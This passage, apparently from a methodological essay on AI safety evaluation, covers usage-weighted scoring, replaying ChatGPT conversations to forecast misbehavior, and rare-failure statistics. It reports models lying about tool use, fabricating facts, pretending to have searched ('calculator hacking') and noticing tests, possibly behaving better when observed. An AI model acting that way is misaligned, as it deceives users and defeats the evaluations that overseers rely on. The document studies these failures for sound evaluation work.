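The result of weighting categories by their share of use depends on how the cases are divided. Suppose half of the tester's cybersecurity prompts are routine questions about passwords and networks, on which model 1 fails 1 percent of the time, and half are requests for malware, on which it fails 9 percent of the time. Its average failure rate on these prompts is still 5 percent. In the logs, cybersecurity makes up 1.9 percent of use, with routine questions at 1.7 percent and malware requests at 0.2 percent. As a single category,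 cybersecurity adds 0.095 percentage points to model 1's score. Splitting it in two reduces that contribution to 0.035 and the total score from 0.285 to 0.225 percent. The scores differ because using a single category weights the prompts within it equally, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. Finer categories reduce the error, but each contains fewer logged requests from which to estimate its share.

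The tester must also decide whether to count requests or users. If 200 security specialists among 50,000 users send all the cybersecurity requests, and those are 1.9 percent of all requests, then cybersecurity has a weight of 1.9 percent by requests but only 0.4 percent by users. With either count, the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole however the cases are divided. The first figure is the chance that the next request is about cybersecurity, and the second is the chance that a randomly chosen user sends such requests.

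Equal weights based on a value judgment can also survive a different division of the cases. A regulator with four legal duties has a reason to use four categories. If it splits the weapons category into five kinds, each kind gets a fifth of the category's 25 percent weight, and model 1's score remains 6.5 percent. The judgment that the duties matter equally fixes the division, so the regulator has to defend its list of duties and can't change it after seeing the results. A tester who weights four categories equally out of ignorance has no such reason for using four, since the same ignorance would also support using eight categories.

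With enough data, even a tester who starts from indifference can get nearly the same estimates however the cases are divided. The rule from the discussion of exchangeability in effect adds one imaginary request to each category, so splitting weapons into five categories adds five imaginary weapons requests instead of one. After 1,000 real requests, one of them about weapons, the estimated share of weapons requests is 0.6 percent with the split and 0.2 percent without it. After a million requests, 1,000 of them about weapons, both estimates are within 0.001 percentage points of 0.1 percent.

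## Whether real use can be estimated well enough

Usage weights give the same score however a tester divides the cases, but someone has to find out what users ask, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know this before anyone has used it. Hamlet doubted that any distribution describes how people use a large program. The most direct test of that doubt for AI models comes from OpenAI, which has the logs of ChatGPT. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reported how well a new model's misbehavior could be predicted by replaying old conversations with the new model.

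### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and add them to the list of known ones.
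4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and count how often it occurs. The result is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

This is a random draw from the logs with each message counted once, so it gives usage weights by message rather than by user.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gave them three releases to forecast. Of the 20 kinds of misbehavior they tracked, 11 involve content that OpenAI's policies restrict, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the replies both before and after release. The comparison therefore tests the forecasts but not the grader, because the forecasts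 would still look accurate if GPT-5 missed half of all cases each time.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts before release. It improved the simulation after release and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

They compared the method with two simpler ones. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the deliberately difficult conversations from its system cards. To turn a failure rate on these prompts into a forecast for GPT-5.4, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models:

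log(rate in real use) = a × log(failure rate on selected prompts) + b

The other method assumes that nothing changes and predicts the previous model's rate.

### How the forecasts turned out

A developer first wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The selected prompts cover nine of the restricted-content categories, which gives 27 cases across the three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the right direction 12 times and the selected prompts 7 times. In the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller, replaying was right 8 times and the selected prompts 9 times, so neither method did much better than chance.

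Three of the selected prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the selected prompts predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replaying scores 9 out of 10 and the selected prompts score 7. Replaying did at least as well as the selected prompts in all 13 cases, but that is too few to establish how large its advantage is.

The predicted and actual rates also agreed fairly well. Over 60 pairs (20 behaviors in each of three releases), their correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies, and over such a wide range, any method that can tell common behaviors from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone,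 the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both.

The table shows five of the 20 behaviors, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
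| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Their worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

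The team had planned to show that replaying beats the assumption of no change. They scored a forecast *p* for a behavior that occurred *K* times in *N* replies by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where a lower score is better. Replaying had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, so it provides no evidence that replaying is better overall. Common behaviors have the most influence on this average, and three of them largely decided it. Replaying gained a lot on lying about tools and lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking combined.

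Williams and colleagues emphasize the behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where replaying came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. It did so in only 3 of the other 9. Focusing on the 11 cases favors replaying, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change. Still, an unexpected threefold rise matters more to a release decision than a small error about a stable rate, and only a method that uses data from the new model can predict such a rise.

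Replaying scored better than the selected prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation because, after seeing the outcomes, it corrected a mistake in how it had calculated the selected-prompt forecasts. The correction made the selected-prompt method stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

These results don't favor equal weights over usage weights. The no-change forecast is also a frequency that OpenAI measured in real use, so a frequentist can accept whichever forecast does better. The research tests whether a developer can predict how often each failure will occur in the next model's traffic, and for most of the 20 behaviors a developer can, to within a factor of about two. It doesn't test whether different categories of request should count equally.

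### Separating changed usage from a faulty simulation

A forecast can go wrong because users start asking for different things, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. After GPT-5.4's release the team could separate the two by having GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. For each behavior,

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on replayed new conversations) × (rate on replayed new conversations / rate on replayed old conversations)

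The first ratio compares the real product with the simulation on the same kind of conversations. The second compares new conversations with old ones in the same simulation, so it isolates the change in usage.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, this means the simulation alone made the forecast too low by a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and it has since addressed that difference.

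A factor of 2.5 comes from error about P, the usage distribution. The rest comes from error about how often the model fails on a given request, which a tester who preferred equal weights would also make with the same faulty simulation. The evidence is therefore more favorable to the frequentist than the factor of 21 suggests. However, the two kinds of error can partly cancel, and this was an easy test of whether estimates hold up as usage changes. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, 2026, the GPT-5.4 ones began on March 12, and both models were chat assistants for much the same public.

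Usage also changes between releases. The team tracked the rates weekly and found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more during one model's time in service than between models, although the largest differences were between models. Some of this variation probably came from OpenAI's changes to the standing instructions it gives the models. The team sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now thinks that using only the latest weeks may have been better.

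OpenAI already uses the method before releasing models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056 percent of GPT-5.5's replies would be flagged as potential harassment without other safeguards. The card also calls the method experimental and warns of "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI detected these biases by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself.

### When models recognize a test

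Correcting the mix of requests is enough only if the model responds to a test request as it would to the same request from a user. A model may behave better than usual when a request looks like a test. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each of six groups of traditional tests, including exam questions, coding problems and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests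 came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily consider during the test that it is being tested. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 26.8 percent of the scheming scenarios, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones. It never did so on exam questions or ordinary coding problems, although the detector recognized nearly all of them as tests. These figures don't measure how much the model's behavior changed, but they do reveal an error that a tester can't remove by multiplying results by P/Q, because that changes only how much each result counts, not the result itself.

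Replaying conversations is harder when the model works as an agent that edits files and calls other programs. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge shown a real and a simulated run side by side picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

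Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in its reasoning in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6 percent of the time. Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehavior, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model voiced a suspicion, Astra's advantage grew slightly, to 57 percent fewer flags. It should have shrunk if Astra had behaved well only because it noticed the simulation. That is reassuring about the comparison, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

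### Requests missing from the logs

The study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding product Codex, and all requests that other companies' software sends to the models. Each exclusion gives some real requests a weight of zero.

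The comparison after release can't reveal the resulting bias, because the team excluded the same traffic from the actual rates. Suppose a developer may examine 60 percent of requests, and a model fails on 0.2 percent of those and 0.6 percent of the rest. A forecast of 0.2 percent would match the developer's later measurement exactly, but the rate over all use would be 0.36 percent. As in Meng's formula, the exclusions do no harm if they are unrelated to failures. That seems unlikely for businesses that send long documents or for people who choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive.

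Asking users for permission is also the right thing to do, so a developer can't treat the gap as only a technical problem. It could instead report the rate as applying to consenting ChatGPT users, which is an honest answer to the reference class problem. Williams and colleagues similarly describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic.

Old logs also contain no requests for things the assistant can do for the first time with a new release, such as sending email or booking flights. The team warns that its results are not evidence of robustness to such sudden changes. Each replay covers only one reply, and earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Replays also cannot reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample.

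### What outsiders can estimate

Outside researchers generally have no access to developers' logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for a public alternative, WildChat, by offering people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of the three newer GPT-5 models. Averaged over behaviors and models, the resulting forecasts of how often behaviors would occur were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a behavior 63.9 percent of the time.

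This accuracy is better than one might expect, given how unusual the conversations are. Sheahan and Carroll note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, that about two thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and that 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. Some errors were also much larger than the averages. Across five OpenAI models, 95 percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviors most closely linked to agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

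Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether the model meant to deceive. In the paper's results, the average error for the deception-related behaviors was a factor of 2.5 with that reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

An outsider can therefore roughly estimate how often a chat model will misbehave. But only OpenAI could measure the estimate's error, because the check required private logs. WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may represent the users of other companies' models less well. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to run the same check on their own traffic.

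Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. They then compared their ranking of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

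Ordinary requests and deliberately provocative ones are very different test cases, so this agreement suggests that the choice of cases sometimes hardly affects a ranking. That happens when some models are better than others on nearly all cases. Sheahan and Carroll also give another explanation, which is that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as complying too readily or stating falsehoods. If so, we can't learn much from either ranking about rare and serious misbehavior. They don't know which explanation is right.

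### Reweighting a fixed benchmark

A tester who knows the usage shares but has no conversations to replay can reweight the results of an existing benchmark. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when human graders have checked only some of the answers. The simplest form of this reweighting is the P/Q correction, which multiplies each result by its category's share of real use (P) divided by its share of the benchmark (Q), then divides the total by the sum of the multipliers.

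Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that only the mix of categories may differ and that results within each category follow the same distribution in both places. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The paper's experiments cover accuracy within categories, not the reweighted score, so they don't test whether this assumption holds for real users.

OpenAI's figures for hateful content show how badly estimating real use can fail. Suppose the selected prompts were typical of all requests that might lead a model to produce such content. The rate of hateful content in real use would then equal the share of such requests multiplied by the failure rate on the prompts, so dividing the real-use rate by the failure rate on the prompts would give the share.

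| Model | Failure rate on selected prompts | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Implied share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 0.24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 0.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 0.68% |

The assumption holds only if such requests became more than eight times as common in the months between GPT-5's time in service and GPT-5.2's. It is much more likely that the models' failure rates changed by different amounts on these difficult prompts and on ordinary requests. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the selected prompts fell by 87 percent and the real rate by 53 percent.

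This is an extreme case, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. With a benchmark of typical questions, the assumption may be close enough to the truth. Writing harder questions to keep a benchmark challenging makes it less plausible, even if the topics stay the same. A developer with access to logs can avoid the assumption by replaying conversations. A developer without logs could grade a small sample of WildChat replies in each category to see whether the failure rates are similar.

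### What a wrong usage estimate costs

If the failure rates are right and the estimated shares P̂ are wrong, the error in a usage-weighted score is

Σ (P̂ − P) × f

This error grows in proportion to the errors in the shares. If weapons requests in the running example were really 0.2 percent of use instead of 0.1, model 1's failure rate would be 0.31 percent instead of 0.29. Other reliability estimates are more sensitive. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, by Chen, Mathur and Rego, simulated programs with incorrect operational profiles and applied four standard models for estimating reliability from test results. Errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile.

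The effect can be large when a tester wants to prove that a system rarely fails. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, study the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At Britain's Sizewell B power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. If a system passes all of *N* tests, the highest failure rate *q* that is still credible with 95 percent confidence satisfies

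(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05

which makes *q* about 3/N. This assumes that the tests match real use. If they don't, the worst possibility is that all the failures lie in the category whose real share most exceeds its share of the tests, and the limit rises to about

(largest P/Q) × 3/N

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five categories, but only six of those tests are in the rarest category. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the rarest category makes up 10.2 percent of use instead of 0.2 percent, the limit rises 40-fold by exact calculation and 51-fold by the formula, which is slightly cautious. Running 300 more tests in that category reduces the rise to about 2.2-fold, and running 300 more in every category removes it.

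The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose a third model passes every one of 1,000 prompts drawn from the running example's four categories. The table shows the highest failure rate in use that is still credible, calculated exactly. Next year's usage is the invented mix from the discussion of reference classes, in which 78 percent of requests are everyday ones and 11.8 percent are about cybersecurity.

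| How the tester divided the prompts | This year's usage | Next year's usage | Worst possible usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to this year's usage | 0.30% | 1.7% | 95% |
| Equally | 1.1% | 0.93% | 1.2% |

The proportional test gives a much better guarantee if usage stays the same, but the equal test gives a better one if usage changes as in the table. No mix of requests can raise the equal test's limit by much. This strengthens the earlier argument for drawing equal numbers of prompts when usage is uncertain, although the limits in the first two columns still depend on usage shares.

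Bishop and Povyakalo also propose a precaution that needs fewer tests, which is to follow the estimated profile but set a minimum number of tests for each category. With 50 very rare categories and a minimum of five tests in each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A minimum this low protects only against small errors in the estimated shares, so the tester still has to judge how wrong the estimates could be.

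Errors in estimating how common rare categories are matter most when a tester weights failures by severity. If a weapons failure counts 1,000 times as much as any other, doubling the share of weapons requests almost doubles model 1's total harm but adds only 0.02 percentage points to its plain failure rate. This share is also the hardest to estimate, because a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain roughly ten about weapons, and chance alone would typically move that count by about three in either direction.

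## What each view can say about rare failures

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000. But a failure in one message per 100,000 would happen about 25,000 times a day on ChatGPT, which receives over 2.5 billion messages a day according to a report cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Replaying old conversations doesn't solve this problem. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new behavior only if it occurred at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher, and they still call traditional evaluations "crucial" for tail risks.

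### What a clean test rules out

As with the reactor software, a tester who runs *n* independent test cases and sees no failures can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate *q* is at most about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms of (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3.0, and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks. A model that passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used adversarial set, could still fail on up to 0.57 percent of such prompts, or 1 in 174.

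For a frequentist, the 95 percent is a property of the procedure, not the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.57 percent. If the true rate were above 0.57 percent, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would produce no failures.

A tester who starts from indifference can state such a probability. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, then after 520 clean results the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.57 percent, which matches the frequentist limit. But with no failures to learn from, the limit depends heavily on which quantity the tester is indifferent about, as in the problem of the iron cubes. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate, from 1 in a million up to 1, gives a limit of 0.14 percent, and starting from 1 in a billion lowers it to 0.08 percent.

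### How far a clean test should change a belief

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The comparison is between two hypotheses, that the failure rate is *p* and that it is half of *p*. A clean test of *n* prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The table gives the number of prompts needed for several standards of evidence.

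| What the clean test achieves | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A model with failure rate *p* is falsely certified if it passes all *n* prompts in a test, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls below 5 percent at 299 prompts when *p* is 1 in 100 and at 29,956 when *p* is 1 in 10,000. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so it is large enough to detect failures that occur on 1 percent of prompts like its own. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 such prompts would pass all 520 about 95 percent of the time.

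Even a single failure can be reassuring if failures should have been common. In 520 prompts, a tester expects 5.2 failures if the rate is 1 percent and 2.6 if it is 0.5 percent, so seeing only one favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven. The same test is much less informative about whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. One failure favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, and no failures favors the lower rate by a factor of 1.3. A tester who started at even odds would give the higher rate a probability of 61 percent after one failure or 44 percent after none.

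Kaur derives the required standard from the tester's starting odds and how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to cut those odds a hundredfold. That is easy for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but for 1 in 10,000 it takes more than 40 times as many prompts as there are in the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined.

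All these figures assume independent trials, so they are too optimistic when the test contains clusters of similar prompts. The tester also has to define a trial. Kaur cites a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 that used 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts produced at least one response that the graders judged worse than a standard refusal. The 95 percent interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Users receive individual responses, but the result doesn't give a failure rate for those because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad.

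### A clean test of different prompts

The rule of three limits the failure rate under the test distribution Q. Kaur proves that, without a further assumption, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate under the usage distribution P. Suppose a model fails on every request in some region A and nowhere else. If A is rare enough under Q, the test will almost certainly be clean. A can still be so common under P that the failure rate in use is arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

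The tester therefore needs an assumption that links P to Q, such as the upper limit on P/Q in Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. If no kind of request is more than 10 times as common in use as in the test, 520 clean prompts limit the failure rate in use to 5.8 percent. For a benchmark of only adversarial prompts, P/Q has no upper limit, because users send many kinds of request that the benchmark leaves out.

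Kaur compared two adversarial benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is evidence against treating the benchmarks as a sample of ordinary use. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send.

### Sampling where failures are likely

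A tester who suspects where the failures lie can choose Q to produce more of them and then apply the P/Q correction, a method called importance sampling. If the tester draws each input xᵢ from Q, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

It is right on average as long as Q has some chance of drawing every input that users send and the model fails on. The choice of Q changes the variance, which is

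(1/n) × [Σ P² f/Q − μ²]

where μ is the true failure rate in use. Because Q is in the denominator, the variance becomes very large if the model fails on inputs that are common in use but very rare in the test. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, describe the ideal Q, which draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every draw would then give exactly μ, so one would be enough. But to construct this Q, the tester would already have to know μ.

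Suppose failures occur in 1 of 100,000 conversations and 90 percent of them fall in a category with 0.1 percent of the traffic. The failure rate within that category is

0.9 × 0.00001 / 0.001 = 0.9 percent

so 10,000 conversations from it will contain about 90 failures. Multiplying by the category's share of traffic gives 0.9 failures per 100,000 conversations, with a standard error of 0.09. A tester who sampled from all traffic would need about 10 million conversations to estimate this part of the failure rate as precisely.

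The rest of the traffic fails about once in a million conversations. If the tester draws another 10,000 conversations from it, almost certainly none will fail, and the rule of three will then give an upper limit of 30 failures per 100,000. Adding about 1 for the known category gives an upper limit near 31 per 100,000 for all traffic, although the true rate is about 1.

If the tester had drawn all 20,000 conversations at random from the traffic, the chance of seeing no failures would have been 82 percent. A test with no failures would have put an upper limit of 15 per 100,000 on the overall failure rate. Using half the test on the suspected category therefore gives a good estimate for that category but doubles the upper limit for the traffic as a whole.

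### When a few weights ruin the estimate

A tester who is too sure that failures are concentrated in the suspected category can do much worse. Suppose the rest of the traffic fails once in 10,000 conversations, so the overall rate is about 11 per 100,000. The tester draws 9,990 conversations from the suspected category and ten from everywhere else. Each of those ten has a weight of 999.

In 999 of 1,000 such tests, none of the ten fails. The tester then reports about 0.9 failures per 100,000 with a small standard error, which is too low by a factor of 12. In the remaining test, one of the ten fails and adds nearly 10,000 per 100,000 to the estimate, making it about 900 times too high. These errors cancel on average, as in Basu's elephant example, but no single test gives a useful estimate.

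The usual result is an estimate that is too low but looks precise. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that standard diagnostic checks can miss this error when testers don't understand how the system works internally. They add that finding more failures doesn't by itself improve an estimate. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), shows that the cross-entropy method, a popular way to search for a good Q, can underestimate risk in this way.

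One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the cases, ε, from P itself, which caps every weight at 1/ε. If half of the cases come from ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 2, so no single failure can dominate the estimate. The tester still needs enough ordinary cases to find the failures that the guess missed.

### The record in driverless-car testing

Engineers who test driverless cars have used importance sampling for a decade because serious crashes are rare. The United States had one fatal crash for every 99 million miles driven in 2013. Zhao and colleagues studied a common danger, another car cutting in front. They identified 403,581 lane changes in records of ordinary driving and modeled the speeds, gaps and closing times. They then made close and fast cut-ins more common in simulation and weighted the results to reflect how often such cut-ins happen in ordinary driving.

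Their simulated car had to drive about 4,000 miles to estimate the crash rate to a set precision, compared with 47 million in ordinary simulated driving. Across near misses, crashes and injuries, the method reduced the distance by factors of about 2,800 to 19,000. Much of this reduction came from simulating only the cut-ins and skipping the driving in between. For near misses, importance sampling itself reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. In similar work on following another car, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) shortened tests by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

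Highway traffic involves many more variables. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by altering fewer than 2 percent of the maneuvers around the test car. At each moment, their program identified the nearby car whose likely maneuvers posed the greatest danger and made that car more likely to do something dangerous. This cut the number of 400-meter tests needed from 43.9 million to 87,400 for one simulated driver, and from 141 million to 23,200 for another.

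To judge which maneuvers were dangerous, the program had to predict how the test car would react. Feng and colleagues based these predictions on standard models of human driving. The first simulated driver was built from the same models, so the predictions were bound to be good. The second had learned to drive by trial and error, so its larger gain is better evidence that the method can work with imperfect predictions. The weighted rates of all five types of accident also matched those from ordinary simulated traffic, to within the precision of the test.

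These results come from simulations in which the researchers could also run the slow method as a check. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, caution that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes, and that many methods handle only short scenarios with few moving objects. In driving, engineers can measure the gap between two cars and know that a smaller gap is usually more dangerous, but there is no comparable measure of how close a harmless prompt is to one that makes a model fail.

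### Rare responses to a single prompt

A failure can be rare because few users send the prompt that triggers it, or because the model seldom gives the bad response to a prompt that many users send. In the second case, a tester with access to the model can calculate the probability of the bad response exactly, without usage logs, because a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write.

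Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that checking a single response can miss harmful behavior, by putting 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the questions. Across 10,000 random responses to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

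To avoid drawing so many responses, they built an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it wrote. They sampled responses from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000.

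Angell and colleagues had another model reword the questions in 25 ordinary ways, and some rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide even to the same question in different words. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are also far too small to check by plain sampling.

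Liu and colleagues generate responses with the original model rather than the unsafe version. Their method starts many responses at once and pauses at intervals to sort them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies those that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. For example, suppose 2 of 100 partial responses look dangerous. The method might continue with 50 dangerous and 50 harmless ones, giving each dangerous one a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.04 percent. If five of the dangerous ones end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2 percent. The estimate is right on average however the method sorts the responses, but good sorting makes it more precise. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 by plain sampling would take around a million responses.

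Searching for rare prompts is harder. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied very small models and outputs that occur on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the output, so it estimated zero. Searching the model's internal activity instead avoided most of the zeros but relied on an approximate description of normal activity. The ranking of methods also depended on how they scored errors. A method that tends to overestimate could rank first when they penalized underestimates heavily.

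Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 responses and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the grader will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it changes only how often each response is drawn and how much it counts.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts so far

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none had appeared. For each prompt in the test, they estimated the probability *p* that the model would respond badly. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts, using the score

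−ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds rises linearly with the logarithm of *n*. This line was fitted to the ten highest scores and extended to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of producing a bad response, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

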